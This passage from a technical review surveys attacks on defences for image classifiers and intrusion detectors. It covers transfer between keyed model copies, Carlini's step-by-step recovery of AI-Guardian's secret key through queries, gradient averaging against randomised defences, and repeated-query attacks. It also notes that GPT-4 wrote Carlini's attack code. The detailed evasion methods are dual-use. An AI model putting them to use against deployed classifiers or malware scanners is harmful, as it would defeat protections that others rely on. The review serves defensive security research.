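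False alarms are a serious drawback for a car. At a false-alarm rate of 4%, the system withstood nearly all attacks on traffic signs, but it had to ask the driver to identify one in every 25 ordinary signs. On CIFAR-10, the strictest alarm setting gave false alarms on more than 20% of images.

The attacks were also weak in two respects. Song and colleagues set the Carlini–Wagner attack to its lowest confidence level to keep the changes hard to see, so its examples barely cross the factory network's decision boundary. The examples transferred more often when larger changes were allowed. Song and colleagues also assume that the attacker has the factory network, the training images and a full description of the method, but they tested only attacks built on the factory network. Such an attacker could make hundreds of networks by the same method and average over them, and the experiments do not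 show how well the cars' networks would withstand that.

### Cost and access

The designs differ most in what another copy costs and in how much the tests let the attacker know.

| | Sitatapatra | Attractors | On-device networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of another copy | Training one network | 2 KB of storage and no training | About 45 minutes on the device for 20 networks |
| Extra work per image | 0.6% to 7.5% more calculation | 0.4 milliseconds on top of 3.5 | Three to eight networks on average, or all 20 |
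| Number of different copies | A few dozen families suggested | Very many | One set of networks per device |
| What the attacker had in the main tests | Everything about a copy with another key | Labels from his own copy | Everything about the factory network |

For comparison, training each copy separately took Zhang and colleagues about an hour on a data-centre processor, and each network took up 78 megabytes of storage.

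Ranking the designs by their transfer rates would be misleading because the rates were measured against different attackers. The 0.5% for attractors comes from an attacker who saw only labels and stopped at the nearest border, while the 39% error rate for Sitatapatra comes from one who had every weight of his own copy. It is fairer to compare what an attacker gains by opening a device. With attractors, he gets the network that all the copies share. With Sitatapatra, he gets a network trained under a different rule from the victim's. With a car that trains its own networks, he gets another sample from a process he can already run himself. On this basis attractors look weakest, although they had the lowest transfer rates.

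### A stronger attack on retrained networks

Shan, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Post-breach Recovery*, tested retrained networks against attackers who do more than move an input across the nearest border between labels. They considered a company that runs a model on its own server and replaces it after a theft. To make each new version different, the company adds unrelated artificial images to the training data, with a separate secret set for each label. For example, one version of a classifier of animals and vehicles might learn to give pictures of stop signs one of its usual labels.

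In tests by Shan and colleagues, attackers had the stolen version of the model and a tenth of the training data, and they chose which wrong label the model should give. On average, their attacks succeeded 97.2% of the time on the stolen version and 86.6% of the time on its replacement. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, at most 27% of attacks transferred between separately trained networks. The two studies used different networks and different limits on changes to the inputs, so the figures are not directly comparable. But they show that retraining with a secret does not by itself keep attacks from transferring. Shan and colleagues also tried methods that train networks specifically to have different weak spots, but these usually failed after the first theft.

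Their own defence, called Neo, therefore accepts that attacks transfer and tries to recognise them. It keeps the stolen network and shows it every image that arrives. An adversarial example usually fits the network it was built on better than any other. If F is the stolen network, G is its replacement and y is the label that G gives, Neo blocks the image x when

ℓ(G(x), y) − ℓ(F(x), y) ≥ T.

Here ℓ is the error, which is small when a network is confident in y. The company chooses the threshold T by testing ordinary images. Neo kept the attackers' success rate at or below 20% through seven to ten successive thefts. Attacks designed to get around the filter typically reduced that number of thefts by less than one.

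This kind of filter would be hard to use for a whole range of cameras. The maker knows which network a thief took from the server, but not which of many thousands of cameras a burglar has been practising on. Checking each image against every camera's network would take far too much computation, so he would first need to find out which copy the attack came from.

### Tracing an attack to its source

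Shumailov and colleagues tried to identify which of four keyed copies of a Sitatapatra model an adversarial example had come from. They trained a simple classifier on 5,000 examples and tested it on 10,000 more. When all the examples were made with the one-step gradient attack, it was right 72% of the time. When they also included DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner examples, it was right 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. A single figure can be misleading here. When the classifier named one of the copies with the most distinctive keys, it was right 81% to 85% of the time, but it recognised fewer than 30% of the examples that had come from those copies.

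Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Tracing the Origin of Adversarial Attack for Forensic Investigation and Deterrence*, designed copies specifically to leave traces. Each copy adds the output of a small keyed network Tᵢ, the tracer, to the scores of a shared classifier C:

Mᵢ(x) = C(x) + α · Tᵢ(x).

The researchers train the tracer so that slight noise in the image changes its output greatly. An attack on one copy therefore tends to push that copy's tracer towards the wrong label. To find the attacked copy, the seller feeds the adversarial example to every copy, takes the two labels with the highest scores, and picks the copy whose tracer most strongly favours the first over the second.

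With five copies of a ResNet-18 network for CIFAR-10, this method identified the right copy for 95.9% to 98.0% of examples, depending on the attack. Across all the networks and images tested, the lowest accuracy at the same tracer weight was 90.2%. Reducing the weight to a third lowered accuracy to 70% in one case.

Fang and colleagues make the tracers differ by rearranging their outputs, which allows 90 copies for ten classes and 1,806 for the 43 traffic-sign classes. They tested at most ten copies. Having more copies increases the chance of blaming an innocent one. If the innocent copies' scores are independent and follow the same distribution, a tracing accuracy of 98% with five copies could fall as low as 64% with 90.

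In the same study, adversarial examples transferred between the copies much more often than the 0.5% for attractors. At the lowest tracer weight, 686 of 1,000 successful HopSkipJump examples transferred, and at the highest weight, 108 did. About a third of the examples from QEBA, another attack that uses only labels, transferred at every weight. Tracing still worked for 75% to 94% of the examples that transferred, so a seller may be able to identify the source of an attack that the keys failed to stop.

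Collusion weakens this protection too. When the attacker built each example to fool two copies, tracing accuracy fell from 98% to 50%. Fang and colleagues raised the accuracy to 97.5% by training a separate main classifier for each of six copies, with gradients that pointed in different directions. This again loses the efficiency of sharing one network, and they report no test with more than two colluders.

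Other papers address the same problem. *Identification of the Adversary from a Single Adversarial Example* proposes marking each customer's copy with a random mask so that an investigator can find the first compromised copy. *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?* (2023) investigates whether traces that attacks leave, even when the maker does nothing to create them, can reveal what kind of model an example was built on.

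Identifying a copy does not identify the attacker, who may have stolen it or bought it under a false name. Tracing with keyed components also requires the maker to keep a record of every copy's secret key, rather than delete the keys once the copies exist. The maker must protect this record, because its theft would expose all the customers.

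## Getting the secret out of a model or device

An attacker who can't steal a key from the maker's records may be able to work it out. A copy's answers contain evidence about its key, and the published parts of the model or the device that runs it may too. The best-documented example is AI-Guardian, a keyed defence that Hong Zhu, Shengzhi Zhang and Kai Chen presented at a leading computer security conference in 2023, claiming a robustness of 98%. In *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian*, Carlini (2023) recovered the whole key and reduced that figure to 8%.

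### A backdoor with a secret trigger

A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model answer differently whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. Usually an attacker plants it. In AI-Guardian the maker plants one on purpose and keeps the trigger secret. The key has three parts:

- a mask M, with a 1 for every pixel that the device keeps and a 0 for every pixel that it replaces
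- a pattern Z, which holds the brightness values for the replaced pixels
- a permutation P, which assigns every label a stand-in

The device first inserts the trigger into the image x:

t(x) = M · x + (1 − M) · Z.

Suppose an image has four pixels with brightness 10, 200, 30 and 90. If the mask is (1, 1, 0, 1) and the pattern's third value is 255, the network receives 10, 200, 255 and 90.

The maker trains one network, f, to do two jobs. It should give an image without the trigger its correct label y, and an image with the trigger the stand-in label, so that f(t(x)) = P(y). If the stand-in for 3 is 7, the network labels a plain handwritten 3 as "3" and the same image with the trigger as "7". The device then reverses the permutation and returns "3":

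g(x) = P⁻¹(f(t(x))).

An attacker who makes f mistake a plain 3 for an 8 has built the perturbation without the trigger. The designers expected the perturbation to stop working once the device inserted the trigger and translated the label back. They also trained the network on adversarial examples built against an earlier version.

Their attacker has every weight of f, because the maker may publish that network for people who don't need the protection. He can also send images to the protected model and see its score for each class, but he doesn't know M, Z or P. The designers argued that he would have to hack the server to get the trigger.

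### Recovering the key part by part

Carlini recovered the mask first. He sent the protected model one black image, then one image for each pixel with only that pixel lit. If lighting a pixel leaves every score exactly the same as for the black image, the device must have replaced that pixel, so the mask has a 0 there. This takes WH + 1 queries for images of W by H pixels, or 785 for the 28-by-28 images of MNIST. The number of possible masks has 237 digits, but the attacker can test each pixel separately, just as attackers recovered instruction keys one byte at a time. For a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, the same search would take 50,177 queries.

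Ten labels have about 3.6 million permutations, and recovering the right one took no queries at all. Training gives f a built-in route from each label to its stand-in, because adding the trigger to a 3 has to turn it into a 7. A perturbation that turns 3s into 7s is therefore much easier to find than one that turns 3s into 8s. For each source class s and target class c, Carlini looked for a single perturbation δ that works on many images of class s:

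min_δ E[L(f(x + δ), c)],

where L is the error and the average runs over images x of class s. He allowed the search only ten steps, so it succeeds only where the change is easy to find. The easiest target for each class turned out to be its stand-in.

With M and P in hand, only the pattern was missing. Carlini ran his own copy of f with a guessed pattern Z′ and adjusted the guess until its scores matched the protected model's:

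min_{Z′} E‖g(x) − P⁻¹(f(M · x + (1 − M) · Z′))‖.

The protected model's scores are fixed numbers in this formula, so he needed gradients only from the public network. Each query supplies ten scores and the pattern has at most 784 unknown values, so he estimated that about 78 queries would provide enough information. He could reuse the 785 answers he already had from the mask search.

He tested each step on 100 models with randomly chosen secrets. Every attempt recovered its part of the key exactly, after rounding the pattern to whole brightness values.

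A server could make the mask search harder by refusing images with a single lit pixel, cutting off customers who send hundreds of nearly identical images, or returning labels without scores. Changing one pixel in 784 almost never changes a label, so without scores the attacker would first have to find an image on the border between two labels, where a single pixel might change the label. Carlini's figures don't show how many queries that would take. But none of these measures protects the permutation, which leaks from a file the attacker has already downloaded. Carlini also developed an attack that sends no queries, and it worked well, though not as well as the full attack.

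### The fall from 98% to 8%

Once he had the key, Carlini could run an ordinary gradient attack through the whole defence. He used a perturbation budget of 0.25, which is standard for MNIST and the same as the designers had used. On the official models, 92% of his attacks produced the wrong label he had chosen. His headline figure of 8% robustness counts the attacks that didn't, and it overstates the defence's robustness because the models' accuracy fell to 0%. He concluded that the scheme makes a model no more robust than an undefended one. The designers acknowledged that his attack works.

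An attacker who starts without the key does as well as one who has it, provided he has the public network and can send 785 queries. He needs to extract the key only once and can then build as many adversarial examples as he likes on his own computer, whereas an ordinary query attack starts afresh for every image.

Carlini chose AI-Guardian partly because he thought it was obviously insecure. He compared its tests with the checklist in the 2019 guide he wrote with colleagues and found results that could hardly be right, which meant that the attacks used in the tests were broken. Pixel values in these images run from 0 to 1, so an attacker with a budget of 1 can replace any image with any other. The designers reported that fewer than 30% of attacks succeeded with a budget of 2, and fewer than 15% when the attacker could replace the central 90% of the image. In one MNIST test, an attack succeeded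 20% of the time with a budget of 0.75 but less than 10% of the time with a budget of 1, although the larger budget permits every change that the smaller one does. The designers also did not try to extract the secret through queries or build an attack that averages over possible keys.

AI-Guardian never defines its key space, which Carlini found to be its most glaring omission. Its designers suggest that users try different patterns, but this gives a maker no mechanical way to draw a key. After a leak, the maker would have to invent a new trigger by hand, so the secret fails the condition that it be easy to replace. Outsiders also can't test the defence properly, because to average over keys they need to know which keys the maker might draw and how often. Carlini had to make up his own rule for choosing keys for the 100 test models.

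Carlini attacked each model with its own recovered key, so his experiments don't show how often an attack on one copy would transfer to a copy with a different key. Zhu, Zhang and Chen designed AI-Guardian for a model on a server. A camera maker who adopted it would have to train a separate network for each key, since training builds the trigger into the network. A burglar could extract the key of his home camera with about one query per pixel, but he would not learn the trigger in the bank's camera this way. The maker would at least have to keep the bank's network private, because publishing it would reveal the permutation.

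### An attack written by GPT-4

Carlini wrote none of the attack code. He described each step in ordinary language, and GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, turned the descriptions into programs. He was certain he would have been faster on his own. GPT-4 rarely made mistakes in routine code, but it did make them in more complicated algorithms. It never asked for clarification when an instruction was unclear.

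Most of the false starts came from the researcher's own ideas. He first tried to recover the trigger before realising he needed the permutation, so the attack failed even though the code ran correctly. His first working version needed hundreds of thousands of queries, and he found the efficient one only later. In 2023 the human still supplied the method, and GPT-4 mainly saved typing. AI systems have since become much better programmers and can work through long tasks with little supervision, so a maker can't expect the effort of writing attack code to protect a key.

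### Keys in intrusion detectors

Researchers had found the same weakness years earlier in programs that monitor network traffic. An anomaly detector learns what normal messages look like and flags unusual ones. An attacker who can predict which messages it will flag can disguise a harmful message as a normal one. KIDS, a keyed intrusion detector from 2010, was designed to prevent this by making both the learned model and the scoring depend on a secret.

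The key determines which characters separate the words in a message. If the separators are "=" and "&", the message "user=anna&id=7" contains the words "user", "anna", "id" and "7". If they are "n" and "d", it contains "user=a", "a&i" and "=7". The detector learns which words are common under its own key, so an attacker without the key shouldn't be able to tell whether his message will look normal.

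*Key-Recovery Attacks on KIDS, a Keyed Anomaly Detection System* (Tapiador, Orfila and colleagues, 2015) showed that an attacker who can send messages to KIDS and get feedback on them can very easily recover its key. The paper presented attacks for two kinds of attacker, and they needed only a few queries. It concluded that KIDS lacks the security its designers claimed.

If the key is the set of byte values that serve as separators, and any set of the 256 values is allowed, there are 2²⁵⁶ possible keys, but an attacker who can test one value at a time needs at most 256 tests.

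Another detector, Anagram, learns which short runs of bytes occur in normal traffic. Its randomised version uses a secret mask to decide how to process each message. *Attacks Against Intrusion Detection Networks* (Pastrana Portillo, 2014) describes a two-stage attack on this version. The attacker first alters a message until the detector almost flags it as anomalous, then makes further changes to find where the mask divides the message. Because a small change to a borderline message can decide whether the alarm goes off, the attacker learns something even from a yes-or-no answer. A borderline image would serve the same purpose against a classifier that returns only labels.

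According to *Randomized anagram revisited* (2014), an attacker can recover the secret mask after interacting with the detector only briefly, and can then evade the randomised detector more easily than the original version. The paper also proposes a simple countermeasure, so its attack doesn't rule out every use of a secret mask.

All these attacks depend on feedback, and an intrusion detector can limit it by sending its alarms only to the security staff, although the sender may still find out whether his message got through. An image classifier, by contrast, usually has to show its answer to be useful.

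### Models stored on phones and other devices

An attacker who has the device can also look inside it. *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024) reviews research on extracting models from phones and other small devices, and on preventing it. In a 2019 study it describes, researchers examined 16,500 Android apps and extracted 211 models. The developers had obfuscated 39.2% of these and encrypted 19.2%, and anyone could read the rest directly. A later study of three app stores found that between 34% and 76% of models had no protection. More than 80 apps contained the same model, so an attacker who studied one of those apps would have learned about all of them.

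Encrypting the model file prevents this kind of mass extraction, but it is less effective against someone who targets one app. Some developers have shipped the decryption key inside the app. Even when the key isn't in the app, the device has to decrypt the model before using it, and researchers have copied models from memory even when the files on disk had three layers of encryption. Nayan and colleagues note that this takes manual work and knowledge of the software involved, so it is hard to do on a large scale.

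An encryption key hides a model, while the key of a keyed copy changes how the model classifies. In both cases, the device must have the key available when it runs the model. Keyed copies are also harder to distribute through app stores, which normally give every customer the same file, so a key inside that file would be the same for everyone. The maker would have to deliver a separate key later or let each phone create its own, and the phone would then need a network that works with that key.

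A stronger protection is a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of the processor that other software can't read. These environments usually run models slowly and have too little memory for large ones, so some designs put only the sensitive layers inside and leave the rest in ordinary memory. Nayan and colleagues warn that the data passing between the two parts can reveal information about the model. Other designs disguise those data with random noise and mathematical transformations.

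Splitting a keyed classifier in this way, with the small scrambler inside the protected area and the large network outside, would not secure it if the scrambler is a pixel shuffle. An attacker who could read the scrambled images in ordinary memory would soon learn the order, and one who could read only the weights could train a bypass, as Rusu and colleagues did. The maker would have to protect the entire network as well as the key, and in many devices the protected area is too small and slow for that.

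Some attackers can infer a model's structure, and sometimes its weights, without reading the memory. They measure how much power the chip uses, what electromagnetic signals it gives off or how long its calculations take. Nayan and colleagues found more attacks of this type than defences, and knew of no industry defence against them. However, the attacker often has to run a program on the same hardware as the victim or share its memory, and collecting the data may expose him. Measuring a camera in someone else's vault is also much harder than measuring one he owns, which he can study for as long as he likes.

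The last option is to ignore the device's contents and train a substitute on the model's outputs. Some of these attacks work even if the model returns only labels. One defence distorts the model's scores, which reduced the accuracy of substitutes by up to 65% and the model's own accuracy by 1% to 2%. Another checks for unusual patterns of queries, and attackers have responded by sending natural-looking images. A substitute doesn't contain the key, but the attacker doesn't need the key if attacks built on the substitute also fool the original.

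Both sides' results need some caution, because Nayan and colleagues found that many projects in this field had no public code or were impossible to reproduce. Those that did run sometimes performed worse on real models than their papers reported.

### Using the chip itself as the key

A device can regenerate its key each time it needs it, instead of storing it, by using a physically unclonable function, a circuit whose output depends on tiny random variations in manufacturing. Copying the memory of a switched-off device therefore doesn't reveal the key. But the chip then uses the regenerated key like any other. The attack on AI-Guardian would work just as well against a mask generated this way, because the attack depends only on how the mask affects the scores.

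A more ambitious approach makes the physical quirks part of the calculation, so that even the maker has no list of the secret values. *Adversarial Robustness by Design through Analog Computing and Synthetic Gradients* (Cappelli, Ohana and colleagues, 2021) describes a defence based on an optical co-processor, which calculates with light. The co-processor applies a fixed random transformation to its input, and the system reduces the results to zeros and ones. The random numbers behind the transformation are unknown, and the researchers consider it impossible to recover them precisely enough if the device is large.

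The optical transformation is nonlinear, and an output of zeros and ones contains much less information than the exact output, so an attacker can't measure the transformation simply by lighting one input at a time. If it were linear and its exact output visible, each output would give him all the numbers that belong to that input, and he could measure the transformation much as Carlini measured the mask.

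An attacker can also try to get around the missing numbers. He sends the image through the real device but calculates the gradient through a smooth digital stand-in. If T is the device's transformation, T̂ is the stand-in and L is the classifier's error, he uses

∇ₓL ≈ (∂T̂/∂x)ᵀ · ∂L/∂T(x).

The last factor comes from the digital layers after the device, and the stand-in only has to supply the device's slope. This technique has defeated many defences that work by hiding gradients, but Cappelli and colleagues could not build a reliable stand-in for their device.

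Cappelli and colleagues could not compute exact gradients through the device during training either, so they combined ordinary gradients with synthetic ones, which are estimates that replace the missing values. The model reached good accuracy on ordinary images, but the same estimates worked less well for constructing adversarial examples. This may be because training averages over many images, so errors in the estimates partly cancel, while an attacker needs a good direction in which to change one particular image. They also found that the random transformation and the reduction to zeros and ones made the model more robust to several black-box attacks.

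Failing to build a stand-in is weaker evidence than proving that none exists. An attacker who owns the device can record as many inputs and outputs as he wants and train a stand-in on them. The trained bypass, which Rusu and colleagues published a year later, is an obvious attack to try because it doesn't need the device's random numbers.

### Hard to measure and still alike

Even if nobody can measure a chip's physical quirks, it may still behave much like other chips of the same design. A burglar with the same kind of camera as a bank doesn't have to learn the physical values in either camera if an attack built on his own also works on the bank's. Small manufacturing differences may not make the two cameras' weaknesses very different.

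Some analog chips store a network's weights as electrical properties of memory cells, and each cell ends up slightly off its intended value. Suppose the toy classifier's 3,072 weights should all be +0.01 or −0.01, and each chip has its own random errors with a standard deviation of 10% of that size. Practically no weight changes sign, so an attack built on one chip pushes every pixel in the right direction on all the others and still shifts the total by about 0.96. The errors provide no protection, even though they differ on every chip and are impractical to measure one by one.

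Larger errors would give more protection but make the chips much less accurate. With a standard deviation of 100%, about 16% of the weights on each chip have the wrong sign. The attack then shifts the total on another chip by about 0.66, still more than three times the shift needed to change the label of an image with a total of +0.2. Errors this large typically move the total of a mid-grey image by about 0.28 even without an attack, so the chips mislabel many ordinary images. The maker could adjust each chip to restore its accuracy, but moving the weights back towards their intended values would also remove the differences between chips.

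The optical approach avoids this conflict because the random numbers don't have to approximate any intended values. Each device can have completely different numbers, and the maker trains the digital layers to work with them. This brings back the need to train a network for every copy, now with a physical device involved each time.

Even completely different random numbers can lead to similar classifiers. Let R_k be the table of random numbers in device k, with n outputs, and suppose they follow a standard normal distribution. Before any nonlinear step, two images x and x′, each scaled to length 1, satisfy

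(1/n)(R_k x) · (R_k x′) ≈ x · x′.

The right-hand side measures how similar the images are, and it doesn't depend on the device. The typical error is at most √(2/n), or about 0.14 with 100 outputs and 0.014 with 10,000. If the device also applies a fixed nonlinear step to each output, the average usually approaches a different measure of similarity that is also the same for every device.

Some classifiers use only such similarities between a new image and the training images. With these classifiers, large devices with unrelated random numbers would give almost the same answers, and an attack built using one device would probably work on the others. Networks trained in other ways may differ more from copy to copy. But making the device larger, so that its random numbers are harder to recover, can also make the copies more alike.

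## Drawing new randomness or switching models between queries

Carlini could recover AI-Guardian's mask pixel by pixel because the device used the same mask for all 785 queries. If it had drawn a new mask each time, he would have learned very little by comparing the scores for two images. Some defences deliberately vary their behaviour between queries, either by randomly changing the input before each prediction or by switching models.

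This also disturbs attackers who don't want the key at all. A query attack makes a small change to the image, checks whether the model's error has risen, and keeps the change if it has. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026), a paper on misleading such attacks, describes random pre-processing as

L_observed(x) = L_true(D(x)),

where L is the error and D is the random change. The attacker is then comparing two errors that each contain their own noise. If the noise is ten times as large as the difference he is looking for, he has to send each image about 200 times and average the results just to bring the noise down to the size of the difference. An attack that normally takes 10,000 queries would take two million.

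Random pre-processing can also change the label of an ordinary image. A device can avoid this by adding noise only to the scores it reports and leaving the label unchanged, but that gives no protection against an attacker who uses only labels.

### Averaging over random transformations

An attacker who has the model's weights can do the averaging on his own computer. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked several randomised defences this way. They call their setting white-box, and by this they mean that the attacker knows the network and how the device draws its random values, but not which values it will draw. If t is a random transformation of the image, he uses

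∇ₓ E_t[f(t(x))] = E_t[∇ₓ f(t(x))] ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ ∇ₓ f(tᵢ(x)).

At each step, the attacker draws k new transformations himself, computes the gradient through each, and moves the image in the direction of the average gradient.

Suppose the toy classifier ignores a random half of its 3,072 inputs at each query. One gradient reveals only half the signs, but gradients from ten draws reveal about 3,069 of them. The attacker can then push nearly every pixel in the right direction, and the attack works whichever half the device ignores next.

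Athalye and colleagues broke a defence that enlarges each image by a random amount, up to about a tenth, and places it at a random position on a blank background of fixed size, giving 12,528 possible combinations. Its designers had tested an attack on a small fixed set of combinations, which left 32.8% accuracy, and dismissed an attack over many more as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% with a budget of 0.031 by averaging over fresh draws, even though they counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten.

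Another defence switches off random neurons inside the network. Its designers had tested it with an attack that took a single gradient step, computed from a single random draw. An attack with many steps and ten draws per step reduced accuracy to 0% at the same budget, and accuracy stayed below 10% under the ten-out-of-ten rule.

### Defences with too little randomness

Four years later, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, found that most of these attacks hadn't needed the averaging. They repeated earlier attacks with one random draw per step, and in most cases used smaller steps or more of them. Against the resizing defence, the attack succeeded on every image with 200 gradient computations, where the original had used 30,000. Against the defence that switches off neurons, 500 computations were as effective as the original 5,000.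 Attacks on three other defences succeeded on between 96.1% and 99.0% of images.

An ordinary gradient attack already averages over the randomness to some extent. If it takes hundreds of small steps and the device draws new values at each one, the random parts of the steps mostly cancel and the part they share adds up. Gao and colleagues concluded that explicit averaging helps only when a defence is random enough, and that most published defences were not.

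Later defences, such as BaRT (2019), used much more randomness. BaRT applies a random selection of image transformations, such as blurring, cropping, colour changes and compression, in random order. Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner rebuilt it for *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) because the designers' code was not available. The designers had attacked BaRT using approximate gradients, which they got by training small networks to imitate the transformations. Each pixel in these networks' output depended only on input pixels up to about ten places away, so the networks couldn't imitate a crop that moves pixels much further. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the rebuilt defence kept 52.3% accuracy under this kind of attack, but only 25.2% when the attack used exact gradients wherever they existed.

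They then built the strongest defence of this type they could, using only transformations with exact gradients and tuning the settings automatically. The table shows its accuracy (%), with a budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 16/255 on Imagenette.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1 | 89.0 |
| AutoAttack with averaging | 61.1 | 85.5 |
| Plain averaging | 33.8 | 70.8 |
| Their improved attack | 29.9 | 6.3 |

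Plain averaging failed on Imagenette because the gradients from different draws differed so much that their average was still mostly noise. The improved attack reduces this variation in three ways. It averages the network's scores before computing the error, which it measures as the gap between the scores of the right class and the highest-scoring wrong class. It gives more weight to the part of the gradient that passes through the network's shortcut connections, which tends to transfer better. It also combines each step's direction with those of earlier steps. Without this third change, accuracy was still 51%. The full attack needed more than a thousand steps before it stopped improving, so stopping earlier would have given a higher accuracy.

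AutoAttack did badly for a different reason. Most of its component attacks stop at the first misclassification, which may be due to chance when the defence is random.

On both datasets, hardened networks without randomness did better than this defence, with accuracies of 45% to 47% on CIFAR-10 and 33% to 37% on Imagenette. Training the random defence on the new attack raised its accuracy to 41.3% on CIFAR-10 and 8.7% on Imagenette, still lower than the networks without randomness. These are small networks from 2022, but someone testing a larger model can make the same mistake of giving up while the gradient is still noisy.

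### Robustness that disappears with training

A network that has never seen randomly altered images makes many mistakes on them, so the maker trains it on such images. Gao and colleagues argue that this training removes the protection, because once the network gives the same answer whatever the random change, an attack works as if there were no change.

They prove this for a simple case. A data point is a single number, drawn from a bell curve centred on +1 for one class and −1 for the other, both with a variance of 1. The best classifier answers according to the sign. The defence adds a random number with a mean of 1 to every input, and the attacker can move a point by up to ε. If ε is 0.5 and the random number also has a variance of 1, their formulas give these percentages:

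| Classifier | Right, no attack | Of those, still right under attack | Right under attack, all points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1 | 82.2 | 69.1 |
| Random defence, no retraining | 71.1 | 85.7 | 60.9 |
| Random defence, retrained | 76.0 | 83.9 | 63.8 |
| Retrained, with a vote over many draws | 84.1 | 82.2 | 69.1 |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness by the middle column, where the random defence seems to help until retraining and voting remove the benefit. The last column shows that the defence makes the classifier wrong so often without an attack that it gets fewer points right under attack than the undefended classifier, or at best the same number. In experiments with real networks and defences, Gao and colleagues also found that robustness fell as a network adapted to the randomness.

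*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which broke a series of published defences, had already concluded that randomness rarely helps unless the defence uses it in a principled way. Gao doesn't rule out better uses of randomness. In slides for a talk on the 2022 paper, Gao notes that random pre-processing still makes black-box attacks harder, and suggests designs that force an attacker to solve several problems whose solutions don't transfer, for example by using independent patches of the image or different kinds of input.

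### Submitting the same image again

Randomness can also help an attacker who has no access to the model's weights and does no calculation. If the device labels an image correctly with probability p at each query, and each draw is independent, it labels the image correctly N times in a row with probability pᴺ. For p = 0.95 and N = 50, this is about 8%, so an attacker who sends the same image 50 times has about a 92% chance of getting at least one wrong answer. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) calls this the "Nag Factor", after children who keep asking until their parents give in. Repeating a query doesn't help against a device that always uses the same random values, because it gives the same answer every time.

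The formula applies to each image separately, so average accuracy alone doesn't determine how much repeated tries help an attacker. If a device is right 95% of the time on every image, 50 tries reduce its accuracy to 8%. If it is always right on 95% of images and always wrong on the rest, its accuracy stays at 95% however often the attacker tries, because repeated tries help only on images where the device is sometimes right and sometimes wrong.

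Lucas and colleagues measured the effect on randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes a majority vote on their labels. They classified 100,000 noisy versions of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped them into votes of different sizes. At every vote size, including the 100 copies the original designers used, the random version did worse against repeated tries than a version with fixed noise. The test images appear to have been unaltered, so a persistent user could get some wrong answers without building an adversarial example.

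Taking a majority vote over more draws makes the device's answers more consistent, which helps the attacker wherever most draws are already wrong. If a two-class network is right on 70% of draws for some image, a vote over 101 draws is almost always right. If an attacker has altered the image so that the network is right on only 40% of draws, the same vote is right about 2% of the time. *Stochastic Security* (2020), which proposes its own random defence, argues that testers should judge such defences by this averaged prediction and use enough draws to estimate it accurately before they declare an attack successful. This is reasonable if the device averages over that many draws, but if it acts on a single draw, the attacker needs only one wrong draw to succeed.

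The argument also assumes that the attacker needs to succeed only once. Malware may have to pass a scanner on the mail server, another on the laptop and a third the following week. If it passes each independent random check with probability 0.53, it passes five in a row about 4% of the time. With a fixed detector, malware that passes once passes every time. Fresh randomness therefore helps the defender when malware must pass every check, and helps the attacker when it needs to pass only one.

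### Fixing the noise

Lucas and colleagues also tested whether the randomness protected these models. They took three random defences, made a version of each that reused the same random values for every prediction, and attacked both the original and the fixed version with gradients. For randomised smoothing, the two versions were equally robust once the vote included about five noisy copies of the image. For a defence that nudges the image towards more typical images before classifying it, the results were nearly identical.

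The third defence, DiffPure, showed a larger difference. To try to remove the adversarial change, it adds random noise to the image and then removes the noise with a diffusion model, a type of image generator trained to do this. Under the attack that Lucas and colleagues used, its accuracy was 88% with fresh noise for every query, 67% with one fixed noise pattern and 83% when it alternated between two. With three patterns, it did as well as with fresh noise. They concluded that most of the robustness comes from removing the noise, a step they describe as non-random, and a smaller part from the random noise itself.

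With only three patterns, however, an attacker who knew them could average over them all. If the attack still failed, it may have been too weak, since it came from AutoAttack, which had also badly overestimated the robustness of the random transformations that Sitawarin and colleagues tested.

Later work supports this suspicion. DiffPure runs its noise remover dozens of times per image, and *ADBM* (2024) explains that computing the full gradient through all these runs takes more memory than is usually available. Testers therefore use approximations, but according to the paper, a reliable test is necessary to avoid a false sense of security, even though it takes a lot of computation. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) examines a common approximation that treats the cleaning step as if it left the image unchanged. This works fairly well for blurring or compression,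 which alter an image only slightly, but diffusion models substantially change even unattacked images. The approximate gradient is then wrong, and the defence looks stronger than it is.

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that earlier tests overestimated the benefit of diffusion models, and that in one study robustness fell to 16.8% once the testers controlled the randomness. This figure and the 67% come from different tests, so the difference between them is not a precise measurement, but it undermines the conclusion that removing the noise provides most of the protection. Much of DiffPure's protection may depend on the attacker not knowing the random values.

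The fixed-noise tests don't measure how well a keyed copy would resist attack if it permanently used one secret noise pattern. The attacker in those tests computed gradients through the same pattern the device used, so in effect he had the key. Lucas and colleagues leave for future work the question of how much less effective the attack would be without it.

Their advice to avoid randomness where possible applies only to white-box attacks, and they acknowledge that randomness can hinder black-box attacks that rely on queries. Randomised smoothing also has a mathematical guarantee that no change below a certain size will alter the vote, but it no longer holds if the noise is fixed and the attacker knows it.

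### Pools of models that expire

A device can also keep several models and change which one answers. Morphence, as Amich, Kaboudi and Eshete (2022), in *Morphence-2.0*, describe it, makes each pool from one base network in three steps:

1. It adds random noise to the base network's weights, separately for each of ten new networks.
2. It retrains each network on its own altered version of the training images, for example rotated or shifted, to restore accuracy and make the networks differ.
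3. It trains some of them on adversarial examples as well.

All ten networks process each image, and the system returns the answer from the most confident one. After a set number of queries (1,000 in the tests), a new pool replaces all ten networks. The second version adds a detector that sends unusual-looking images to the hardened networks. The maker has to produce new pools at least as fast as users exhaust the old ones, so a popular service needs either a large supply of pools or a long interval between changes.

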